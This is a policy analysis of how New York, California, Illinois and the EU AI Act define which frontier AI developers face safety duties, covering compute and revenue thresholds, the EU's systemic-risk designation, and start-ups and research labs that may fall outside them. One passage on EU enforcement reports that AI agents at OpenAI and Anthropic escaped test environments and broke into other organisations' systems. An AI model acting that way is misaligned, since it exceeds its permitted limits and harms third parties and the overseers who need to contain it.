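New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own compute cost was above $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Developers would have calculated the cost of the final training run at average American cloud prices, regardless of what they actually paid.

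This test would have covered less as computing became cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. The run costs more than $100 million only if each chip-hour costs more than about $1.44.

The clause on distilled models was also weaker than it looks, because it mainly covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own larger ones. A company that spent $6 million distilling another developer's frontier model would have had a frontier model of its own. But with total spending far below $100 million, it would not have been a large developer, and the bill put duties only on large developers.

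When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) adopted California's wording instead.

Morrison Foerster describes the change from a spending test to a revenue test as narrowing the group of large developers. That is true for well-funded start-ups, which could have met the spending test without any sales. For established companies, the new test can be wider, because a corporate group with billions in revenue now counts as a large developer even if its only training run above 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million.

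| Version | Model | Size of developer | Whose money counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | No test | Not applicable |
| SB 53, amendments of July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | $100 million in annual revenue | The developer's |
| SB 53, final | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue | The developer's and its affiliates' |
| RAISE Act, original | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | The developer's |
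| RAISE Act, amended, and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue | The developer's and its affiliates' |

New York kept rulemaking power for a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can also consider further reporting or publication requirements. California gives its agency no similar authority, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The New York office cannot change the statute's definitions, but it might be able to require more of smaller, partly covered developers without new legislation.

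Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of the act, a company that newly qualifies as large has 90 days before the audit duty starts, but no similar delay for the framework. Penalties in Illinois, as in New York, can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) therefore advises developers below the thresholds to monitor their growth and prepare well in advance.

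New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. This should help outsiders, because many AI start-ups are private and do not publish their revenue. If a developer with a very large model and customers in New York is missing from that state's list, it either considers itself below the revenue threshold or has not complied.

### An example of the delay

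Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion and had revenue of $40 million in 2025. In March 2026 it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a frontier developer that month, but its 2025 revenue is too low to make it a large one. The run takes about 58 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so the model could be on sale by July. The laboratory has to publish the basic transparency report when it releases the model.

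In 2027 the laboratory earns $700 million. It is still not a large developer that year, because it earned $40 million in the preceding calendar year, 2026. If revenue comes in evenly, the 2027 total passes $500 million in September, but the laboratory does not become a large developer and owe a framework until January 1, 2028. That is 22 months after it started training and about 18 months after it started selling the model. SB 53 gives it no grace period, although it will probably not have closed its 2027 accounts by then.

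The lower threshold of $100 million from July 2025 would not have made the laboratory a large developer any sooner than January 2028, because its 2026 revenue was below both thresholds. For a company that grows this fast, looking back a full year matters more than the exact threshold.

If New York's original spending test had been in force, it would have applied much sooner. The run takes about 139 million H100 hours, which would cost $278 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The laboratory would have become a large developer as soon as it finished training, and would have needed a written safety protocol before it released the model.

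The delay has no upper limit, because the laboratory might never be required to have a framework if it sold nothing. If it earned $480 million in 2027, the requirement would not apply until 2029 at the earliest.

### The case for sparing start-ups

Anthropic, which expected SB 53 to cover its own models, supported the exemption in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. Anthropic wrote that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

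The compute threshold already exempts most small companies, because they do not develop powerful models. The revenue test makes a difference only for a company above that threshold.

A better argument for a revenue test is that compliance burdens small companies more. A start-up has few compliance staff, and much of the work of writing a framework and assessing models against it is the same whatever the company's sales. If that work cost $5 million a year, it would take 12.5% of revenue at a company with $40 million in sales and 1% at one with $500 million. If only established companies can easily afford to comply, the law may also protect them from new competitors. The committee defended the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for all.

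However, revenue is the wrong comparison for a company funded by investment. The same $5 million is less than 0.2% of the $3 billion the example laboratory has raised, and a small part of the cost of its training run. The exemption makes more sense for a small group that trains on donated computing. It will also make more sense for ordinary start-ups as computing becomes cheaper and they can train past 10^26 operations without large sales or large investors.

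Competition can also be an argument against the exemption. Anthropic warned in its letter that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and it praised SB 53 for "creating a level playing field". An exempt rival with a comparable model puts the same pressure on the companies the law covers.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test in a joint letter, arguing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". The trade groups' members include some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties. But the California report supported their objection, and they quoted its warning that thresholds based on the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players".

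The report also warned that such thresholds could bring in big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids this because, to be covered, these companies would also have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. However, the law can still miss key players with low revenue.

The revenue test misses developers with very large training runs and few sales. DeepSeek, the trade groups' example, is a weak example of this because its models at the time used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold would have excluded the company whatever its revenue.

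### Whether developers would hold their revenue down

A size threshold can give companies a reason to stay small. Many French labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, start at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees. It estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

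A Spanish threshold is closer to SB 53's because it also uses revenue and leads to more scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studies a tax unit that monitors firms reporting more than €6 million in revenue. Firms clustered just below that threshold to avoid stricter enforcement, even though tax rates do not change there.

These studies make it plausible that AI developers would try to stay below a revenue threshold, but doing so would cost them far more than it costs the firms studied. A French firm that stops at 49 employees may give up only one or two hires. A developer that expects to grow from $400 million to $800 million in a year would have to turn away $300 million in sales to avoid writing a framework. Paying California's maximum penalty many times over would cost less.

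Developers are more likely to use cheaper methods of staying below the threshold. One whose revenue is close to $500 million in December could move a contract to January and delay coverage by a year. It could also license its model to an independent company that sells access to it, so that only the licence fees count as its own revenue. The affiliate rule prevents this only if one company controls the other or both have the same owner. Under-reporting sales, an option for the Spanish firms, would be riskier for a developer that has to show audited accounts to investors.

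Such behaviour would be difficult to detect from the outside. The French and Spanish economists had records of many thousands of firms, enough to see a cluster below the threshold. Perhaps a few dozen developers will train models past 10^26 operations in the next few years, and only a handful are likely to have revenue near $500 million at any one time.

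## Systemic-risk status under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to particular models and sets no minimum revenue for their developers. A developer that puts a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market must assess and mitigate the risks of large-scale harm. A model gets this status either through its capabilities, for which the act uses training compute as a proxy, or through a European Commission decision.

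### The legal test and the presumption

The rules apply only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

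Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. The act provides for benchmarks and other technical tools to judge capabilities, but the Commission had not yet specified any when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. In practice, the test was training compute. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

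The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, mitigate the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft or attack. Most relevant providers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and signatories commit to writing a safety and security framework. A developer that refuses to sign must still follow the rules and show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own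 measures with those in the code, and it can expect more requests for information.

### Notice and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring its compute, because later training may take the model over the threshold.

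The laboratory in the earlier example raises $3 billion, starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2026 and sells the model from July. If it intends to sell in Europe, its notice is due at about the time the run starts. California does not require it to have a framework until January 2028.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call into question the presumption of systemic risk. Suitable evidence includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and details of the model's design, data and tools. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a mediocre model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a much better case than one at 3 × 10^26.

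A provider cannot escape systemic-risk status by pointing to safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the test until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the provider's arguments against the status. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

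Because the standard is relative, rebuttal is easier for companies behind the frontier. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that performs as well as the leaders' models did a year earlier. The company can argue that its model does not match the current most advanced ones, even if the same abilities worried regulators when the leaders reached them. The Commission could reply that "the most advanced models" are a group and that the company's model still belongs to it. The guidelines do not specify how far behind a model must be for the rebuttal to succeed.

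### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use, according to a recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

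The recital calls for an overall assessment, so a model need not meet every criterion. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The criteria can therefore cover abilities that training compute measures poorly.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, but an alert does not oblige it to do so. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms, and its tasks include warning of systemic risks and advising on how to classify models.

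If the Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP, the provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, so it has broken no systemic-risk rule by doing nothing before then. The Commission can also designate a model above 10^25 FLOP whose provider failed to give notice. The duties then date back to when the model met the systemic-risk test, and the Commission can fine the provider.

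Starting six months after the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so the provider cannot simply repeat that the decision was wrong. It could argue that newer models have overtaken its own, which is likely to be true within six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

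If a fast follower's model is well behind the leaders, it does not have capabilities equivalent to theirs, even if it could help someone build a weapon, so the Commission could not designate it on that basis. The Commission could instead rely on the model's impact, for instance if it has very many users, but a capable model with few users might meet neither test.

### No revenue floor

A company with no sales can owe the full set of systemic-risk duties, because the act covers models that a company supplies as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Publishing a model's weights for free download can therefore bring a company under the act. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they have systemic risk.

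The act's concessions to small and medium-sized companies mostly concern rules other than those on systemic risk. These companies can use simpler documentation and quality management for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and have free access to supervised test environments. Regulators also consider their size when setting penalties. None of this removes the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The code of practice states that small companies should have simpler ways to comply and mentions relief from some reporting commitments, but small signatories must still have a framework.

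The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company without revenue can therefore be fined up to €15 million, whereas SB 53's civil penalties do not apply to it.

This approach puts more pressure on small companies than California's does. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost per operation, a training run just above the EU threshold would cost perhaps $10 million. Assuming compliance costs $5 million a year, it would add 50% to that in the first year. A small company with an unremarkable model can contest its systemic-risk status, but it has to comply while the Commission considers its arguments. A small company with one of the world's most capable models gets no relief, which is reasonable if the aim is to control risk.

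### Who remains outside

Providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates their models, and the Commission does not expect these providers to notify it. The other ways to fall outside these duties depend on what a developer does with its model.

The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they offer a model in the EU through an app, a programming interface or a download. To stay outside the rules, a developer must clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU, including the use of its model in other companies' products there. If a customer ignores the exclusion and sells a product containing the model in the EU, the customer takes on the duties of the model's provider, even though it may know far less about the model than the company that trained it.

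Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the act. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a product released under a new name in 2026 may still qualify for the delay if it comes from an older model's run. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does, because developers rarely disclose which pretraining run a product comes from.

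The act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Its definition of a general-purpose model separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

These exclusions matter most for a laboratory that trains models with a lot of compute but doesn't release them. If it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for research, it has no duties under the act, however capable the model is.

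The guidelines treat even a model used only internally as placed on the market if the company uses it for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory would probably be covered if it used its model to screen European job applicants, or to write paid reports for European clients who never have access to the model.

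It is less clear whether the act covers the laboratory's strongest model if the laboratory uses it to write code and design experiments for a smaller one, and sells only the smaller one. The large model may have been essential for creating the product but not for providing it to customers. The guidelines do not discuss this case. On a narrow reading, a company could automate much of its AI research with a model that the act never covers.

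A developer's duties also depend on its plans for the model. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of the large pretraining run and expects risk assessment from then on, so a laboratory that intends to sell its model in Europe should begin its assessment during training. Another laboratory doing the same training with no plans for release has no such duty, and the Commission cannot easily check what either intends. If the second laboratory later decides to release its model, it has to notify the Commission, but by then it has finished training.

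California's framework duty depends on revenue and not on release, so the two laws miss different companies.

| Developer | Framework duty under SB 53 | Systemic-risk duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue; model of 2 × 10^26 on sale in California and the EU | No | Yes |
| The same start-up, using the model only for research | No | No |
| Laboratory whose parent company has $50 billion in revenue; model of 2 × 10^26 used only for research | Yes | No |
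| Company with $2 billion in revenue; model of 2 × 10^26 on sale in California but not the EU | Yes | No |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue; model of 2 × 10^25 on sale in both | No | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue; model of 5 × 10^24 on sale in both | No | Only if the Commission designates the model |

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since August 2, 2025, a year before it gained the power to impose fines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts to monitor models during that year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months (European Commission, *AI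 Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It prefers to try technical discussions before using these powers. The Commission first used them that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

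The best-known cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

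These cases may settle how far the research exclusions go. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that some lawyers argue the exclusions put testing beyond the act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's position would be strongest if the escaped models came from the same pretraining runs as models already on sale, because it treats models from the same run as one model. Since OpenAI and Anthropic already provide models on the EU market, a victory for the Commission might not affect a laboratory that releases nothing.

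There is much less public information about which models are covered. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP by early December 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) does not mention a designation or a qualified alert, and neither does the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting. Some unofficial websites describe designation decisions, but they are not good evidence without confirmation from the Commission.

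*Article 52*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to exist. The August announcement links to the guidelines and codes of practice but not to a list of models. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer notified the Commission, successfully contested its model's classification or ignored the rules.

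The AI Office can also find developers it has missed through the channels it has opened for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on others' models. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre were testing Chinese models with published weights alongside American and European ones. Such tests could supply evidence for a designation. But the office's capacity is limited. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, and they also have to supervise the leading companies.

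Tests are especially important for open-source models below the threshold. Most other providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of qualifying open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, so the Commission may have no documents showing that a model deserves designation. But it can download the model and test it without the developer's help.

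### Users as a measure of risk

One proposal would give the Commission a simpler basis for designating models, the number of people who use them. Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy led a study of this measure for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which released it with five other external studies in October 2025. They call the measure reach and define it as the number of people who interact with a model directly, for example through a chatbot, a programming interface or an image generator.

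The study argues that wide use can make even an unremarkable model a source of systemic risk. A single biased or misleading answer does little damage, but the same bias in millions of daily conversations could reinforce stereotypes or change public beliefs. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study proposes that providers report their user numbers to the AI Office every month. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while models with millions of users could face additional oversight. Most companies already track these numbers, so reporting them should cost little.

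The legal basis for designating models by their reach is arguable. Annex XIII mentions reach, and Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact". But the act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a provider with a popular but unsophisticated model could argue that it is excluded. The study acknowledges practical and political objections: more providers would come under the rules, regulators would need expertise in bias and misinformation, and governments may not want oversight to extend beyond frontier models.

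The number of users is a reasonable measure of the social harms that the study describes, but a poor measure of the catastrophic risks that American safety frameworks address. A model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous even with only a thousand users if one of them wants to build such a weapon. User counts also miss developers that use their models only internally, and they would understate the use of published weights, because a developer cannot count people who run copies on their own computers.

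### Discretion compared with a fixed rule

The EU's rules are better suited than California's to correcting a mistake in the compute threshold. If a developer builds one of the world's most capable models with 8 × 10^24 operations and offers it in Europe, the Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model on its own, whereas California would have to amend SB 53 to cover it.

However, a fixed threshold applies even if the regulator has not noticed the developer. The company compares its own numbers with the law and is in breach if it ignores the result. Designation requires officials to learn about the model, evaluate it and defend a decision that the provider may contest. The provider has no systemic-risk duties in the meantime. If it has published the weights, a later order to withdraw the model will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

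The Commission's discretion also makes the law less predictable, since a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP cannot rule out designation. Because its duties start only once the Commission informs it, the possibility of designation does the company little harm, but also gives it little incentive to write a framework in advance.

The Commission appears not to have designated any models. This may be because equivalence to the most advanced models is a demanding standard that no model below 10^25 FLOP has met. But the Commission has not published any assessment of models just below the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined them and found none that qualified, or has not yet examined them.

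## New companies and research laboratories with little revenue

Several AI companies have raised billions of dollars while selling little or nothing. If one of them trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 would not require it to write a framework, because its revenue would be too low. None of them is publicly known to have trained such a model.

### Four well-funded start-ups

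Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and planned to release no products before reaching superintelligence. It has no revenue, and only 33 people list it as their employer on LinkedIn, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). The article also cites PitchBook's estimate that SSI had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when Nvidia took a stake that press reports put at $5 billion. SSI says the money will let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), but it has not said how much compute it had before. Its release plan may also be changing. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product could be close.

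Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has released several models and runs a platform where customers fine-tune them. It raised $2 billion in 2025, according to an automatically written brief, DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. Reports differ on the size of its next round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported at least $1 billion, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported $5 billion to $6 billion. In November the company was still preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

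According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company's first model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the parameter-based formula, that is 1.1 × 10^25 operations for pretraining alone. Reinforcement learning adds to that, so Inkling is probably just over the EU's threshold and is far below California's. The company would have a reasonable case for rebutting the EU's presumption, since it wrote in the announcement that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed.

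Reflection AI builds models with published weights to compete with Chinese ones. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in March 2024, and its chief executive put its valuation at $25 billion in April 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that the company signed a $6.3 billion deal in June for Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre and a $1 billion deal in July with the cloud company Nebius. Its revenue is not public. It has agreements to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, but in mid-October its own hosted service was still free.

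The training compute of Reflection's model, Beam, is harder to estimate than Inkling's because so much of Beam's training was reinforcement learning. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes a four-week run on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and achieved 40% of it, the run used about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. But chips often achieve a much lower percentage in reinforcement learning, because they are idle for much of the time while the model finishes its attempts.

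An estimate based on the number of attempts is much lower. Beam has 23 billion active parameters, and generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter. If each attempt is assumed to be 100,000 tokens long, the run would have used only 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining Beam on as many tokens as were used for Inkling would add 6.2 × 10^24. Beam's total could therefore be between about 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. That range includes the EU's threshold but is well below California's.

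Flapping Airplanes, the youngest of the four, started in late 2025 and raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It aims to train AI with less data and compute, so it may never need a training run large enough to meet either threshold.

The table gives each company's likely status based on its released models, assuming that the companies with published weights have not excluded the EU.

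| Developer | Funding and valuation | Revenue | Training compute | Framework duty under SB 53 | Systemic-risk duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia; valued at about $32 billion | None (known) | Undisclosed | No, because it has no revenue | No, if it uses its models only for research |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Reported $2 billion in 2025; seeking $5 billion at $40 billion | Undisclosed | Inkling: 1.1 × 10^25 before reinforcement learning (estimated) | Probably not, because of compute | Probably, unless it rebuts the presumption |
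| Reflection AI | Valued at $25 billion; compute contracts of $7.3 billion | Undisclosed | Beam: 8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 (estimated) | Probably not, because of compute | Unclear |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion in October 2026, at $6 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably not | Probably not |

### How much compute a funding round buys

The cost of a training run depends on the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and their hourly price. Under the earlier assumptions of H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million.

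The price is the least certain of the three, but $2 an hour is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which is $50,000 per H100. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $1.43 an hour before electricity and staff. The run would cost $417 million at a rent of $3 an hour and 20% of peak speed, or $69 million at $1.50 and 60%.

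No company can spend all its money on one training run, because it also has to pay for salaries, failed experiments, data and the computing that its customers use. The next table therefore also shows what happens at the $2 price if only a tenth of the money goes into the final run.

| Money available | Operations if all of it goes into one run | Operations if a tenth does | Share needed to reach 10^26 |
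|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Flapping Airplanes' October round) | 7.2 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 14% |
| $2 billion (Thinking Machines' reported 2025 round) | 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7% |
| $7 billion (SSI's funding before Nvidia) | 5.0 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2% |
| $7.3 billion (Reflection's compute contracts) | 5.3 × 10^27 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 2% |

A multi-billion-dollar funding round can pay for a training run above California's threshold. Even at the highest of the three prices, the run would take only 6% of what SSI had raised before Nvidia's investment. A company with $1 billion would have to spend 42% of it, a big risk to take on a single model.

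A company also needs enough chips in one place. Finishing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of peak. Reflection has already used a cluster of 10,500 GB300s, which would take about 110 days at the same efficiency. If SSI spent all of a $5 billion investment on hardware at Epoch's price, it would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and could finish the run in about a month.

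### Why companies that could cross the line have stayed below it

Thinking Machines and Reflection probably stay below 10^26 operations because they sell to businesses that care about the cost of each answer, which rises with the number of active parameters in a model. Reflection calls Beam a "workhorse" and penalised it during training for using unnecessary tokens.

A model as small as Inkling cannot easily reach California's threshold. It would need about 406 trillion pretraining tokens, nine times as many as it had. Thinking Machines could instead keep the 45 trillion tokens and build a model with 370 billion active parameters, but running that model would take about nine times as much compute per token.

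The company has since moved towards even smaller models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters that performs about as well as Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presents a successor with 17 billion active parameters as far better than either. If the successor used as many tokens as Inkling, its pretraining would have needed 4.6 × 10^24 operations. Unless reinforcement learning more than doubled that total, the successor is below the EU's threshold, even though Inkling is above it.

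Some observers have worried that companies will deliberately stop just under 10^26 operations, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. These two companies show no sign of doing so. Inkling is not close to California's threshold, and its pretraining run went 11% over the EU's. Thinking Machines could have stayed below the EU threshold by stopping at 40 trillion tokens, and a company trying hard to avoid regulation would probably have done so.

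SSI's position is different because it has no customers. Sutskever argues that the returns from scaling up current language models are diminishing, and he wants to find another method. 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that when Nvidia invested, Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling. A large training run within the next year, rather than years of small experiments, would fit that statement and the planned tenfold increase in compute.

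SSI would become a partly covered developer as soon as it began such a run. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, SSI is very unlikely to be required to have a framework before 2028, however soon it starts selling something.

Nvidia's investments probably don't bring SSI or Thinking Machines over the revenue threshold. Nvidia's revenue is far above $500 million, so SSI would immediately meet the test if Nvidia controlled it. But at SSI's reported valuation of $32 billion, $5 billion buys roughly 14% to 16% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes the new money. Half of Thinking Machines' planned round would buy about 6%. These stakes are too small to give control by themselves. Nvidia also supplies SSI's chips and has had rare access to its secret research. A court would therefore want to see the contract, but a supplier with inside knowledge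 does not necessarily direct a company's policies.

### Non-profit, university and government laboratories

For laboratories outside the private sector, the first question is whether SB 53 applies to them. The act regulates a "person" who trains a frontier model, but the text that AGORA reproduces defines neither "person" nor "gross revenues". In ordinary legal usage, a non-profit corporation is a person, as is a private university such as Stanford, and nothing in the act exempts charities.

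It is less certain that SB 53 covers public bodies. California courts often read general words like "person" to exclude government agencies unless the legislature indicates otherwise. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the California False Claims Act, but that the private operators of charter schools were. By the same reasoning, SB 53 might apply to Stanford but not to the University of California. The purpose of SB 53 would count against that result, because public ownership does not make a dangerous model safer.

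Federal laboratories almost certainly fall outside the rules, since states generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but this does not exempt companies that sell to the government. If Reflection became a large frontier developer, it would still need a framework, but the framework would not have to cover risks from the Department of War's lawful use of its models.

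These institutions can exceed the revenue threshold more easily than start-ups can. A large research university takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants, gifts and hospitals, all of which would presumably count as gross revenue. It would need a safety framework as soon as it began a training run above 10^26 operations, whereas SSI would not. An independent non-profit could also become a large developer through a single gift. American accounting rules generally let a charity record an unconditional pledge in full when the donor makes it, so a promise of $600 million over five years might count as $600 million of revenue in the first year.

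New York avoids part of this problem by exempting academic research at accredited colleges and universities. Cooley notes that the exemption also covers Empire AI, a research partnership between public and private institutions in the state. It does not cover independent non-profit institutes or companies that professors start outside their university. California has no comparable exemption.

The EU AI Act is clearer about who can have duties, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies. A public laboratory can still benefit from the exclusion for models developed and put into service solely for research. But a laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to use in commercial products may struggle to argue that research is the model's only purpose.

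In practice, these laboratories train on a much smaller scale. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, is a useful example because it publishes its models with their training data and code. Its Olmo 2 32B, released in March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. That comes to 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold and 1% of California's.

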